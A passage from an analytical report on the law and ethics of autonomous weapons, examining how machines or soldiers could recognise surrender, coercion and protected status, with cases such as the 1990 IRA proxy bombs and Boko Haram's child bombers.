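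Umbrello and Wood imagine a brigade of Coalition tanks in the Gulf War that meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no radio, so they can neither damage the tanks nor call for anyone who could, and no one else is nearby for them to harm. In Umbrello and Wood's view, these men are arguably hors de combat, even though they are healthy, armed and have not surrendered. The tank crews may drive past, disarm them or capture them, but may not simply open fire.

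If some Coalition foot soldiers walk beside the tanks, the Iraqis are in an even worse position than before, but they can kill somebody, so they are lawful targets again. Umbrello and Wood conclude that a person's status depends on whether he has any power to harm the other side, not on whether he can defend himself.

Umbrello and Wood apply the same reasoning to an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, that passes over a heavily armed enemy company in the hills on its way to attack an insurgent leader. They think the drone should arguably leave the company alone, because the company has no means of hitting it. If the drone is escorting a team of Navy SEALs through the same hills, it may attack. No fixed list of protected people would produce both answers, so they want commanders to keep the power to change a weapon's targeting rules during an operation, for instance as districts of a city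 change hands.

This would help a machine in one respect, because comparing rifles with armour plate is easier than detecting a false surrender. But the machine would also need to work out who else the men in the hills could harm, and that may depend on a patrol its sensors cannot detect.

Existing practice also counts against this view. Armies regularly attack soldiers who cannot hit back, and the law lets them attack a combatant asleep in barracks. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct response to the example of a train carrying tanks and their crews far behind the front, which everyone accepts as a lawful target. They also allow attacks on people who are in a position to harm others, without saying how soon those people must be able to do so. The company in the hills might meet a patrol in ten minutes or in a week. Their article is more convincing as a case for reading Article 41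 generously than as an account of how armies apply it.

### How well a machine would have to do

Sparrow offers three possible standards for how well a weapon must recognise surrender. The lowest is to do as well as soldiers actually do, including soldiers who are negligent or don't bother to look. The second is to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort. The highest is to come close to perfection, on the ground that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all, and that machines need not share the limits of human eyes and attention. Sparrow does not choose between them. A defender of autonomous weapons who cares mainly about reducing wrongful deaths should accept the lowest, since any machine that beat it would save lives.

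A high score at naming actions in video would not be enough to meet even that standard. A program that correctly labels clips as "raises arms" or "carries long object" has shown only recognition, in Winter's sense. A test of judgement would need scenes that look alike but differ legally, such as a sincere surrender and a feigned one, or a wounded man crawling for help and an unhurt man crawling to a firing position. Soldiers would have to judge the same footage in the same few seconds, so that their answers could be compared with the machine's.

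The results would also have to include separate counts of missed surrenders and false detections, because surrenders are rare and a machine could miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy.

Neither a machine nor a soldier could tell from footage of two ammunition trucks which driver is protected. A test of direct participation would therefore also have to supply the surrounding facts, including misleading ones, and allow the answer "not enough information". In a real attack, that answer should normally mean holding fire.

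### Fixed profiles and changing people

The ICRC states that autonomous weapons cannot reliably interpret context or resolve ambiguous gestures. Its source is Sparrow's article, which was ten years old by then and is weak support for a claim about what machines can do in 2025. But the ICRC's main argument against using these weapons on people would still hold if the technology improved considerably.

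It starts from the ICRC's view that when the officer activates the weapon, he must judge every strike it might make. He can do so with reasonable confidence only if the targets are likely to keep the same legal classification until the weapon strikes. This is usually true of a warship but may not be true of a person.

The ICRC also argues that there is no complete list of the signals that show a person is protected, so no target profile could include them all. It therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon could be used without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Like Sparrow, it cites the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, which it thinks swarms of these weapons would be especially likely to violate.

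A learned system does not need a short, handwritten profile and could respond to thousands of cues at once. But the ICRC holds that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, and it is particularly worried about machine learning. A profile rich enough to capture what a simple one misses might therefore be too opaque to use lawfully. Enough realistic testing might reduce this problem by letting an officer predict how often a system goes wrong in given conditions, even without being able to explain each output. However, the ICRC asks for explanation too, and it doubts that probabilities would be enough for complex swarms.

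A better reply is that the weapon could attack only people who are firing at that moment. It would then not need a list of every sign that a person is protected, since the white flag, the crawling man and the half-lowered rifle would not trigger a strike. Sparrow discusses this option and accepts that anyone who is firing has not surrendered. Article 41 supports him, because it withdraws protection from a person who commits a hostile act.

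This would make the weapon much less useful to an army. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop shooting when it was near, which Sparrow says they could do without perfidy, and the weapon could not attack troops who were moving into position. He grants that it would still be useful if its presence overhead stopped the enemy from firing. If it also struck within a second or two of the shot, it would meet most of the ICRC's concerns about soldiers who surrender or are wounded.

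A weapon that responds to gunfire would not meet the concern about civilians. On Melzer's reading, a villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them from looting and killing is not taking a direct part in hostilities if he uses no more force than he needs. The weapon would kill him anyway, because his rifle makes the same flash as an insurgent's. An army could therefore use it lawfully only where people had first made sure that no civilians there had a reason to shoot.

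## What law and ethics say about people forced to take part

A weapon that responds to gunfire would also kill a man who is shooting only because someone is holding a pistol to his head. Most soldiers would shoot him too, and it would usually be legal, because coercion has little bearing on whom the law allows soldiers to attack. Moral philosophers give coercion more weight, though they disagree about how much and why.

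### Civilians who act under threat

Melzer judges belligerent nexus by an act's purpose, not the person's motives. Even civilians forced to take part and children below the lawful recruitment age therefore "may lose protection against direct attack".

Melzer makes two exceptions. The first is for people who are totally unaware of the part they are playing, such as a driver who does not know there is a remote-controlled bomb in his vehicle. The second is for people who have completely lost their physical freedom of action, such as someone whom fighters physically force to give them cover in close combat. Melzer thinks these people are not really acting at all. They keep their protection, and an attacker must count their expected deaths as civilian harm.

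The father at the checkpoint fits neither exception. He knows what is under the tarpaulin, and his hands and feet are free.

Motives are hard to judge in a split second, which explains why soldiers need not find out whether a driver is acting freely, but not why they may ignore coercion they already know about. If the father's wife had phoned the checkpoint an hour earlier and told the soldiers everything, they would not have to guess at his motives. He would probably still lose his protection under Melzer's wording, because the purpose of the bombing would not have changed.

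Soldiers who did know might still have to hold back. Melzer also recommends that force against a lawful target not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. If the soldiers could safely stop the truck with a steel barrier, that would be a reason not to shoot the father.

The experts disagreed about this recommendation, according to Melzer (2008), *Fifth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a summary of their last session. Some objected that it mixed IHL with human rights law, and feared that it would make the whole document less useful on the battlefield. Others thought the subject too important to leave out. One expert who wanted it deleted said that it tried to put into legal terms the idea that even an enemy who is fighting is a human being, and that this was impossible.

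An army's rules of engagement, its orders on when soldiers may use force, can forbid them to shoot people whom IHL allows them to shoot.

### Conscripts and the ban on compulsion

A conscript has less protection than the father, because his status as a soldier makes him a target even if he does nothing and was forced to enlist. The same seems true of a man whom an armed group abducts and trains, since Melzer does not ask how a fighter came to have his combat role.

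The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes the thinking behind this in *Child Soldiers* (2010). Since wars are going to happen, lawyers want a neutral rule that both sides can follow. It permits every combatant to attack certain targets and protects him from prosecution if he attacks only those. An exemption for unwilling soldiers would be very hard to apply, because the enemy cannot see who is unwilling and every soldier would have a reason to claim that he was.

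IHL deals with coercion mainly by prohibiting it. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a party to a war may not make protected enemy civilians serve in its forces or do work directly related to military operations. Nobody may compel medical or religious staff to do tasks that conflict with their humanitarian mission, and all parties must do everything feasible to keep children under 15 out of the fighting. These rules do not prevent a state from conscripting its own adult citizens.

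Breaking one of these bans does not make the coerced person immune from attack. A commander who sends a 12-year-old boy to the front with a rifle has broken the law, but the soldiers facing the boy may still be allowed to shoot him.

### Human shields

The law gives involuntary human shields more protection. IHL forbids using civilians to shield a military target, and under Additional Protocol I the attacker still has duties towards those civilians when the enemy breaks this ban. Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, does not explicitly mention shields. But *Rule 97. Human Shields*, from the ICRC's study of customary law, notes that people have often equated shielding with hostage-taking, which Protocol II prohibits.

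Melzer's experts generally agreed that involuntary shields are not taking a direct part in hostilities, but they could not agree about voluntary ones. Melzer's own answer depends on whether the shield is a physical obstacle. He shows how a shield might lose protection with cases like that of a woman who stood in front of two fighters so that they could shoot from behind her billowing robe. A crowd that gathers on a bridge to deter an air strike would keep its protection, because a bomb could still destroy the bridge, even though the crowd makes the attack harder to justify.

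The case of the woman with the robe also shows that the rules are hard to reconcile. If she was there because the gunmen had threatened to kill her son, she would be an involuntary shield, protected under the experts' general agreement. But Melzer's exception covers only people who have completely lost their physical freedom, and she could still physically walk away. If a threat against her son is enough to protect her, it is hard to see why the same threat does not protect the father in the truck. He is delivering a bomb while she is only standing in the way, but standing in the way can also amount to direct participation.

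The United States has changed its position on human shields. In June 2015 its Defense Department published a Law of War Manual that seemed to exclude both willing and unwilling shields from the proportionality rule. An early commentary on Just Security, a website about law and national security, applied this to a block of flats with a single combatant inside. On that reading, if he had gone in intending to use the residents as shields, an attack that destroyed the building and killed them all would not be disproportionate.

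The department revised the manual in 2016. Just Security reported at the time that commanders now "must consider" civilians in or near a military target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* quotes a new requirement to take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to shields.

The legal scholar Adil Haque welcomed most of this in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*, but he objected to a remaining passage that let attackers consider the enemy's responsibility for using voluntary shields when deciding whether the harm to them would be excessive. Haque argued that proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and that the enemy's wrongdoing changes neither. Attackers are responsible for killing the shields even though the enemy is responsible for using them. Attackers also seldom know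 whether people near a target are there by choice.

The British manual similarly says that the enemy's unlawful activity "may be taken into account". Haque suspects this passage is meant for courts judging past attacks, not for officers planning new ones.

The US Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a further revision in 2023, which discusses at greater length how to decide whether someone is a lawful target. But the manual can protect human shields only if people apply it. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch has not concluded that these changes unlawfully increase the danger to civilians, but says it will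 try to find out whether they do.

### Are soldiers morally equal?

Many people would accept that soldiers may lawfully kill a conscript but still wonder whether killing him wrongs him. Philosophers discuss this question in terms of liability to attack. A person is liable if, because of something he has done, attacking him does not wrong him.

The political theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides are morally equal. They threaten each other, so they may kill each other, whichever side is in the right. "Innocent" comes from the Latin for people who do no harm, and on this view it applies to civilians but not to anyone who is fighting. Soldiers who are forced to fight may also be killed, because they are as dangerous as volunteers.

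In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins base the same equality on something like a contract. People who join an armed force give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, and in return gain permission to attack them. This works reasonably well for volunteers. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins say that conscripts need a more complex argument, but they do not give one. The father in the truck has not agreed to any such exchange.

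McMahan rejects moral equality. If a murderer attacks you and you fight back, you become a threat to him, so Walzer's principle would entitle him to kill you in self-defence. McMahan thinks this is plainly wrong, and concludes that only an unjust threat can make someone liable to attack. On this view, soldiers defending their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right to life, and in general the invaders may not kill them.

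McMahan then argues that posing an unjust threat is not enough to make someone liable to attack either. In his example, someone slips a drug into another man's drink. The drug takes away the man's self-control and makes him obey any instruction, and the poisoner tells him to kill an innocent woman. She can save herself by killing either of them. Almost everyone thinks she should kill the poisoner, although the drugged man is the one attacking her. McMahan infers that liability depends on moral responsibility for the threat, and that the drugged man is not liable because he has none.

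Most people believe that you may not kill an innocent bystander to save your own life. McMahan can find no difference between the bystander and the drugged man except their places in the chain of events, which neither chose. He concludes that we ordinarily may not kill the drugged man either, and admits that this goes against common sense, including his own. He allows that killing such a person might still be permissible as the lesser evil, if it would prevent something much worse.

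Whether a coerced person is responsible depends partly on whether his act is justified or excused. A justified act is the right thing to do in the circumstances, like breaking a window to get a child out of a burning house. An excused act is wrong, but we blame the person less for it, or not at all. The father who drives a bomb at four soldiers to save one son probably has an excuse, but it would be hard to call him justified, since he is trying to kill four people who have done nothing to his son. If the group were holding a whole school, some people would think he was justified, and then it would be much less clear that he had made himself liable.

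McMahan's theory is hard to apply to whole armies. Many soldiers who fight in an unjust war are conscripts or have believed their government's lies, so their responsibility may be slight. If slight responsibility is enough to make them liable to attack, then civilians who voted for the war or built its weapons may be liable too. If it is not enough, a country may have no right to shoot many of the soldiers who are invading it. Critics have pressed McMahan on both of these unwelcome implications.

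### Child soldiers

McMahan tests his view on an invented case that he says is not untypical. Armed men enter a village and threaten to kill an 8-year-old boy or his parents unless he kills his best friend in front of everyone. They then take him to a camp, where they brutalise and indoctrinate him for several years. When he is 11 or 12, they give him drugs and a light automatic weapon and send him to fight for an unjust cause.

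If the boy no longer has the moral resources to refuse, he is in the same position as the drugged man. The soldiers facing him can justify shooting him only as the lesser evil, and they must accept greater risks to themselves to harm him less. McMahan thinks their commander might even have to order them to fight in a way that would get more of them killed.

McMahan doubts that most child soldiers are like this, though. The legal category includes everyone under 18, and a 17-year-old is not very different from a 19-year-old in an ordinary army. Even a badly abused child may know that it is wrong to massacre villagers. He thinks the most reasonable view is that child soldiers in general have reduced responsibility and are therefore less liable.

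A person can be partly liable, meaning that it takes more to justify harming him than harming someone fully liable. An aim that would justify killing a fully responsible soldier might not justify killing a child soldier, though it might justify wounding him. Soldiers may also have to take more risk to spare the child than to spare the adult.

Sutherland (2023), in *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, agrees that responsibility comes in degrees and argues that soldiers owe child soldiers restraint as a matter of justice. She presents this as a disagreement with McMahan, who suggests that mercy could explain why we want soldiers to hold back. A soldier who shoots too readily violates the child's rights if justice requires restraint, but is harsh without wronging the child if restraint is only merciful.

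Sutherland points out that former child soldiers often feel guilty, and takes this as a sign that they hold themselves partly responsible. Norman Okello, whom the Lord's Resistance Army made into a child soldier, told a journalist that his first killing had changed him from innocent to guilty. But guilt is weak evidence of responsibility, because people feel guilty about things they could not have prevented. In McMahan's example, the armed men make the boy kill his friend so that guilt will cut him off from his village and tie him to them.

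McMahan has two other objections to her kind of view. The first is that it might not work in practice, since soldiers can rarely tell how responsible a particular child is. The second is that when a soldier must kill or be killed, no less harmful option is available, so it is unclear what reduced liability would change. Restraint makes the most difference when soldiers have alternatives, such as falling back or waiting for the children to run out of ammunition.

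### Four drivers at one checkpoint

The truck example shows where law and ethics differ. Suppose that the truck does contain a bomb, that the armed group is fighting for an unjust cause and the soldiers for a just one, and that the driver could be any of four people. The first is a volunteer. The second is the father, whose son is the group's hostage. The third thinks he is delivering cement. The group has chained the fourth to the steering wheel.

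The unaware driver is Melzer's own example, but this report applies Melzer's reasoning to put the chained man under the second exception. He fits there only if he cannot control the truck, perhaps because the group has locked the steering and wedged down the accelerator. If he can still brake, he has some physical freedom left and is in much the same position as the father. McMahan does not discuss any of the four cases, so in the last column of the table this report applies McMahan's reasoning too.

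| Driver | May soldiers target him, on Melzer's reading? | Does his death count as civilian harm? | Is he liable, on McMahan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Father | Yes | No | Yes, but less than the volunteer |
| Unaware driver | No | Yes | No, if he had no reason to suspect |
| Chained man | No, if he cannot control the truck | Yes | No |

The law does not rule out an attack that kills either of the last two drivers. As with the ammunition truck, the soldiers may attack the vehicle itself as long as the expected harm to the driver and anyone nearby is not excessive. One civilian death will seldom be excessive if the bomb would otherwise destroy the checkpoint. The soldiers must look for a less harmful way to stop the truck, but they may not find one in ten seconds.

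McMahan's theory is more demanding here. If the bomb would kill thirty people in a market behind the barrier, shooting the unaware driver is plausibly the lesser evil. If the bomb would kill only one soldier, that soldier may do no more to the driver than he could do to a bystander. This seems to require him to let himself die, which few people would accept and no army would order.

Law and ethics disagree most about the father. Legally he is in the same position as the volunteer, but on McMahan's view the soldiers morally owe him restraint that they do not owe the volunteer. They might have to fire at the engine first, or wait a second or two longer before shooting. Soldiers who do not know which of the four is coming would have to show the same restraint to all of them, including the volunteer, or to none.

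McMahan's answers also depend on which side has a just cause. If the soldiers at the checkpoint were unjust invaders, they would generally have no moral permission to kill the people resisting them, and even the volunteer might not be liable. IHL leaves out the question of just cause because both sides would claim to have one.

### Should the same permissions cover machines?

In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) accepts that the law is right to let soldiers kill some morally innocent people, but she denies that this is a reason to let autonomous weapons do the same.

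She calls people "morally innocent" if they still have their right not to be harmed. IHL lets soldiers kill such people in two cases. It permits incidental harm to civilians in pursuit of an unjust aim, though in her view no harm is proportionate to such an aim. It also permits attacks on soldiers who have done nothing to lose their rights, such as Ukrainians defending their country.

She gives several reasons for keeping these permissions. It is often hard to be certain whether a cause is just, and soldiers in battle can rarely work out who has kept their rights. Some of those fighting for an unjust cause are under duress or have been deceived by their leaders, like the Russian soldiers who believed they were going to liberate Ukraine from fascists. It would be unfair to forbid such people to defend their lives.

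Machines do not feel fear or act under duress, and nobody can blame or excuse them. Eggert concludes that an autonomous weapon could comply perfectly with international humanitarian law and still do wrong on a massive scale. She would ask whether the weapon can spare people who have a right not to be harmed. One possible law for such weapons would permit harm only when the targets were overwhelmingly likely to be morally liable to be harmed.

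She considers the objection that an autonomous weapon is only a weapon, and that the permission should not change with the equipment. A person who uses one may be as deceived about the war as a person who uses a rifle. She answers that a good reason for letting people do something wrong is not automatically a good reason for letting them automate it. That is true, but it does not show that the reasons fail to apply to autonomous weapons, so each one has to be examined separately.

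The self-defence argument applies only partly to machines. A gun turret has no life to protect, so it would be absurd to let it kill the father to save itself. But if the turret is protecting soldiers behind it, they have as strong a claim to be defended against a truck bomb as they did when they held the rifles themselves.

A machine would lack almost all the information that a soldier lacks. A faster processor would not reveal the father's motives from the barrier. If a machine did have the evidence, such as an intercepted call in which the group threatened his son, it could pass that evidence to a soldier, and the case for protecting the father would be just as strong with a soldier at the barrier. The same goes for whether the war is just, because a government that sends machines to invade its neighbour will program them on the assumption that its cause is just.

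The soldier has ten seconds to decide and may be about to die. An allowance for such haste and fear does not obviously extend to the officer who switches on the turret at noon, who is in no danger from the truck and has had hours or weeks to consider who might be driving it. Eggert's argument is most convincing when applied to this officer and to the people who wrote the turret's instructions.

However, deciding in advance may also justify more force. Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do. One of their reasons is that people can know beforehand how the machine will behave, and may change their behaviour as a result. If everyone knows that the turret stops every truck, the armed group gains little by taking the father's son, but it would have a reason to take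 more hostages if the turret spared drivers who seemed to be acting under duress.

Their other reason is that the programmer does not yet know whom the program will harm or save. The father might have supported a strict rule a month earlier, when he was more likely to be queuing at the checkpoint than attacking it.

Neither reason is decisive at a real checkpoint. An armed group that does not care what happens to its drivers may keep sending them even if most trucks fail to get through, and by the time a truck appears, a particular man is already in it.

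A stricter rule for machines could also backfire. Shany (2025) reports in *Programmed to Obey* that supporters of autonomous weapons think these could harm civilians less than weapons under human control. If they are right and the law forbids the turret to fire unless the driver is almost certainly liable, the army will send soldiers instead, who may lawfully shoot the father and could also hit the farmer whose brakes have failed.

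Eggert suggests limiting autonomous weapons to attacks on property or to nonlethal force until the law protects individual rights better. She does not claim to have settled whether states should ban these weapons, and she concedes that separate laws for different types of weapon seem unworkable.

McMahan's demand for restraint supports something close to this. The main objection to asking soldiers to take more risk to spare coerced people is that the soldiers may die. Using a machine reduces that danger. An army could put an unmanned barrier 300 metres up the road, well away from its own soldiers, and let the truck drive up to it. The driver might live if the truck stopped, and the army would lose some equipment if the bomb went off. The barrier would not have to tell the four drivers apart, but somebody would have to make sure that nobody else was close enough to be hurt.

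## Whether coercion can be recognised before an attack

If an army has no barrier 300 metres up the road, it can show the father in the truck any restraint it owes him only if somebody notices, before anyone fires, that he is acting under threat. This is difficult because the threat and the act usually happen in different places. The armed group threatened him in a house, perhaps the night before, and his son is still there. When the truck comes round the bend, the only remaining evidence of the threat is what the father knows and whatever shows in his face.

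### Who could see the signs

There is sometimes evidence that the driver of a vehicle carrying a bomb has been coerced. His captors may tie him to his seat, ride with him, follow behind, or threaten him in a phone call that someone intercepts. The army may already know that the group kidnaps people and sends them out with bombs, or the driver may shout for help.

| Sign | Soldier at a checkpoint | Drone crew | Automated system |
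|---|---|---|---|
| Restraints | Yes, from a few metres away | Rarely, because the roof of the vehicle hides them | Only with a camera close to the driver and training on what to look for |
| Armed escort | Only if the escort comes close | Often, if the crew was already watching the road | Yes, if it has tracked the vehicle since the escort dropped back |
| Intercepted threat | Only if someone radios the checkpoint in time | Only if intelligence staff pass it on | Yes, if it has access to the calls and can link one to this driver |
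| Known pattern of forced recruitment | Yes, from a briefing | Yes, from a briefing | Only as a figure that somebody enters |
| Call for help | Yes, and the soldier can ask questions | Gestures perhaps, but usually no sound | Words, if it has a microphone and knows the language |

The drone crew has the best view of the road behind the truck, where the captors may be waiting. Software could search thousands of intercepted calls, which no soldier has time to do, but it would have only seconds to match a voice on one of them to this truck. The soldier has a poor view of the road but can see a rope and hear a shout. An army that combined all three sources would recognise coercion better than one that relied on any single source.

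A known pattern of forced recruitment is weaker evidence than the other signs, because it does not distinguish this driver from anyone else the group sends out.

### The proxy bombs of 1990

On 24 October 1990 the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group, forced three men to drive bombs to British army positions in Northern Ireland. Hansard (1990), the official record of the British parliament, contains Northern Ireland Secretary Peter Brooke's statement from that afternoon.

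Shortly after four in the morning, a van carrying about 750 kg of home-made explosive blew up in the search bay of a checkpoint outside Londonderry and killed five soldiers. The driver was Patsy Gillespie. Gunmen had earlier taken over his house in the city, abducted him and held his family hostage. Thirteen hours after the explosion, Brooke could tell parliament only that the abducted householder was still missing. CAIN's *Patsy Gillespie Plaque*, a page in an Ulster University archive, records that the bomb exploded before Gillespie could get out. WAVE Trauma Centre's *Kathleen Gillespie*, a page about his widow, says that the IRA had strapped him into the van and that he saved other people by shouting a warning.

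A few minutes after that explosion, an elderly man whose family the IRA was also holding pulled up in a van at the Cloghoge checkpoint near Newry. According to Royal Irish's *Ranger Cyril Smith is killed in Newry*, the regiment's account, the driver leapt out shouting that there was a bomb. Smith led him to safety, then ran back to make sure the other soldiers were safe. The bomb killed Smith as he passed the van, and the driver survived with a broken leg.

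At about a quarter to eight, another man arrived at a barracks in Omagh tied to the seat of his own car. The sentry freed him before the bomb partly exploded, and nobody was hurt.

The gunmen, the drivers and the families held hostage knew what was happening, but nothing in Brooke's statement suggests that the soldiers did. At Cloghoge the van stopped at the checkpoint as any motorist's would, and the soldiers learned about the bomb and the driver's predicament when he told them. A gun turret that fires on speeding vehicles would not have reacted to the van. Gillespie and the man at Omagh had restraints on them, but a soldier would have had to come close to notice, as the sentry at Omagh did.

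### Girls with bombs in Nigeria

Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group in north-eastern Nigeria, used children in a similar way and on a much larger scale. Amnesty International (2024) documents the abductions that led to such missions, including that of a survivor who was about 11 and selling goods outside when fighters told her to follow them or die. UNICEF's *Use of children as ‘human bombs’ rising in north east Nigeria* (2017) counted 83 child bombers in less than eight months of that year, including 55 girls, most of them under 15, and a baby strapped to a girl.

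Although this pattern was public knowledge, guards at a checkpoint still could not tell whether a girl walking towards them had a bomb, or whether she wanted to use it. *Boko Haram* (Searcey, 2017), a New York Times report, describes interviews with 18 girls who survived such missions. Fighters had tied explosive belts to the girls' waists or pushed bombs into their hands, dropped the girls off on empty roads and watched from a distance with guns. All 18 resisted and got help from soldiers or civilians.

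Hadiza, who was 16, walked to a checkpoint with a 12-year-old girl who was also wearing a bomb. Hadiza thought the soldiers would be suspicious of such a young child walking in the bush without a parent, so she told the girl to wait by a tree and went ahead to explain. The soldiers believed her and helped both girls out of their belts.

Approaching soldiers or guards for help was dangerous. Searcey cites United Nations figures showing that 13 children aged 11 to 17 died in the last three months of 2016 because others mistook them for suicide bombers. The Independent reports UNICEF's warning that nervous soldiers sometimes kill women trying to surrender. The same article describes a civilian force that shot a woman approaching its outpost, after which her bomb exploded. The guards had good reason to fear people who approached them, though some of those people were asking for help.

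Captors can impose a visible sign that observers mistake for willingness. *How Boko Haram Trains Abducted Women and Girls to Be Suicide Bombers* reports that some bombers wore their hair in a style reserved for burials, and interprets this as a sign that they were ready to die. But Maimuma, one of the girls in Searcey's report, was 14 when militants gave her a burial hairstyle before sending her to bomb a group of soldiers. She knew the bomb would kill her and did not want to use it, so it would have been wrong to treat her hairstyle as evidence of commitment.

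The interviews cannot show how many of Boko Haram's bombers acted under duress. Reporters could speak only to girls who had survived, most of whom had refused to carry out their attacks. Those who detonated their bombs left no explanation of whether they acted out of terror or belief in the cause.

### Captives in uniform and carriers who do not know

A coerced civilian can also be made to look like a combatant. Ayman Abu Hamadan, a 36-year-old Palestinian, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by TribLive, that the Israeli military held him for two and a half weeks in northern Gaza in the summer of 2024. He said he had to enter houses in army fatigues, with a camera fixed to his forehead, to check for bombs and gunmen, and that soldiers threatened to kill him if he refused. Nadav Weiman, who directs the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, told DW that soldiers who had served in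 Gaza had repeatedly given similar accounts.

A Palestinian gunman inside one of those houses would have seen what looked like an Israeli soldier coming through the door. Software that recognises combat dress would have made the same mistake, probably with high confidence.

The captives were in danger from Israeli troops too. NationofChange's *Systematic abuse* (2025), a summary of the Associated Press investigation, mentions an incident report about a Palestinian whom one Israeli unit shot by mistake while another was using him as a shield. To prevent this, the officer who filed the report recommended dressing such people in army clothes, which would make them safer from Israeli troops but expose them to attack by the enemy. The unit that held the man knew he was there against his will and could have told the other unit by radio.

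The Israeli military says it strictly prohibits using civilians as shields, and declined to comment on the officer's reports. The accounts come from former captives and soldiers, some of them unnamed, but they agree on the odd detail of the uniforms and cameras.

A person who does not know what she is carrying shows even fewer outward signs. New Lines Magazine describes a woman in Ukraine whose contact in Russian intelligence had told her she was delivering a large amount of money. Her handlers tracked her to the target and detonated the package remotely. She had no threat to fear, so even a perfect detector of fear would not have distinguished her from an ordinary visitor. Yet on Melzer's reading of the law, an unaware carrier keeps her protection from attack while the father, who knows about his bomb, loses his, so the person with the stronger legal claim would be harder to recognise.

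Other carriers know they have a bomb but not that they are meant to die with it. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine stops Russian plan to exploit teen in suicide bombing*, Ukraine's security service said that a Russian operative recruited a teenager in December 2024 to plant a bomb at a military site near Kyiv, without telling him that the plan was to kill him in the explosion. The security service says it arrested the people behind the scheme. It presumably discovered the plan to kill him by investigating them, since the teenager could not have revealed it.

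The facts can remain uncertain even after an explosion. On 11 March 2025 a bomb in the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk killed a boy of 17 and badly injured one of 15. Protz (2025), in *Explosions in Ivano-Frankivsk*, reports that Ukraine's security service and police found that Russian agents had detonated it remotely while the boys were carrying it. Arab News adds that, according to the security service, Russia had recruited the boys to make bombs and plant them near a railway station, so they knew they were handling explosives. But *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage* describes a device that went off prematurely, which suggests an accident. The claim that the boys' handlers killed them deliberately comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war and made the claim the day after the explosion.

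Conscription in occupied territory is also hard to recognise, because conscripts wear the same uniform as volunteers. Russia has drafted men from Crimea, which it seized from Ukraine in 2014, into its own forces. Russian draft officials know these men's names. Ukrainian soldiers may know about the draft, but they will usually learn that a particular soldier was drafted in Crimea only if he surrenders or they capture him.

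### What a frightened face is worth

At Cloghoge and in the Nigerian interviews, soldiers learned about the coercion because the victims spoke to them. An observer who cannot wait for someone to speak has to rely on how that person looks and moves.

Suppose 5% of the drivers at a checkpoint are acting under duress, and 60% of them show visible distress, such as shaking or crying. So do 20% of the other drivers, some of whom are simply afraid of armed soldiers. In this invented example, distress is a fairly informative sign of coercion because it is three times as common among coerced drivers.

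Out of 1,000 drivers, 50 are coerced, and 30 of these look distressed. So do 190 of the remaining 950. The probability that a distressed driver is coerced is therefore 30 out of 220:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.136, or 13.6%

About six in seven distressed drivers are not coerced. Of the 50 coerced drivers, 20 look calm, and they make up 2.6% of all drivers who look calm.

The result depends heavily on the 5% rate of coercion, which is the figure an army is least likely to know. If only one driver in 1,000 were coerced, as might be true of ordinary traffic, a driver showing the same distress would have a 0.3% chance of being coerced. If soldiers already knew that a truck held a bomb, and half the group's bombers were hostages, the chance would be 75%.

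A rope is much better evidence. If captors tied up one in ten coerced drivers, and only one in 10,000 of the other drivers were tied up, there would be about a 98% chance that a tied-up driver was coerced, even with the original 5% rate of coercion. But looking for ropes would miss 45 of the 50 coerced drivers.

A soldier who learns that the figure is 13.6% cannot conclude that the driver is a hostage. Even if he were certain, the driver would not usually regain legal protection. But a chance of about one in seven is too high to ignore, and what the soldier should do about it depends on the harm that holding fire could cause. If he can get behind a wall and shout, he should, even if the chance were only 5%. If the truck is two seconds from a crowded market, holding fire might not be justified even if he knew for certain that the driver was a hostage.

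A program that spared drivers only when the probability of coercion exceeded 50% would treat the distressed driver the same as the calm one. Passing the estimate to whoever is deciding whether to warn the driver or shoot would be more useful.

If coerced drivers carry bombs and most other drivers do not, a distressed driver is more likely than others to be carrying one. A system designed to find threats could therefore learn to treat tears as a reason to fire. It would then kill the father sooner because he was afraid, when his fear ought to be a reason for a little more patience.

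### Missing records

Training software to recognise coercion would require many recorded examples in which somebody had established whether the person was coerced. Armies rarely have such records. A checkpoint camera may show a person setting off a bomb, but not whether anyone threatened him beforehand.

Aisha, another of the girls in Searcey's report, watched fighters strap a bomb to her 10-year-old brother and drive him away on a motorbike. She later learned that he had blown up soldiers at a barracks. Footage from the barracks would have gone into a database as a suicide attack, and someone would have had to find Aisha and believe her before labelling it "coerced".

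Survivors also have reasons to keep quiet. Most of the girls told no one except the security forces who had helped them, and some hid the story even from their parents. A Nigerian public service advertisement portrayed bombers and their families as collaborators, or as people the militants had drugged or brainwashed. Analysts who shared that view would label many coerced girls as willing.

The remaining examples would come disproportionately from people who had asked for help. Software trained on them might learn to recognise a girl who stops, raises her hands and speaks to a soldier. It would have few confirmed examples of a girl who is just as frightened but keeps walking, and it would probably classify her as a volunteer.

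### Rules that an enemy can exploit

If soldiers spared everyone who seemed to be acting under duress, an armed group would soon tell its volunteers to cry, or would tie their hands with a knot they could slip. A machine might be easier to fool than soldiers if it always responded to the same cues, because the armed group could send unarmed drivers to find out what they were.

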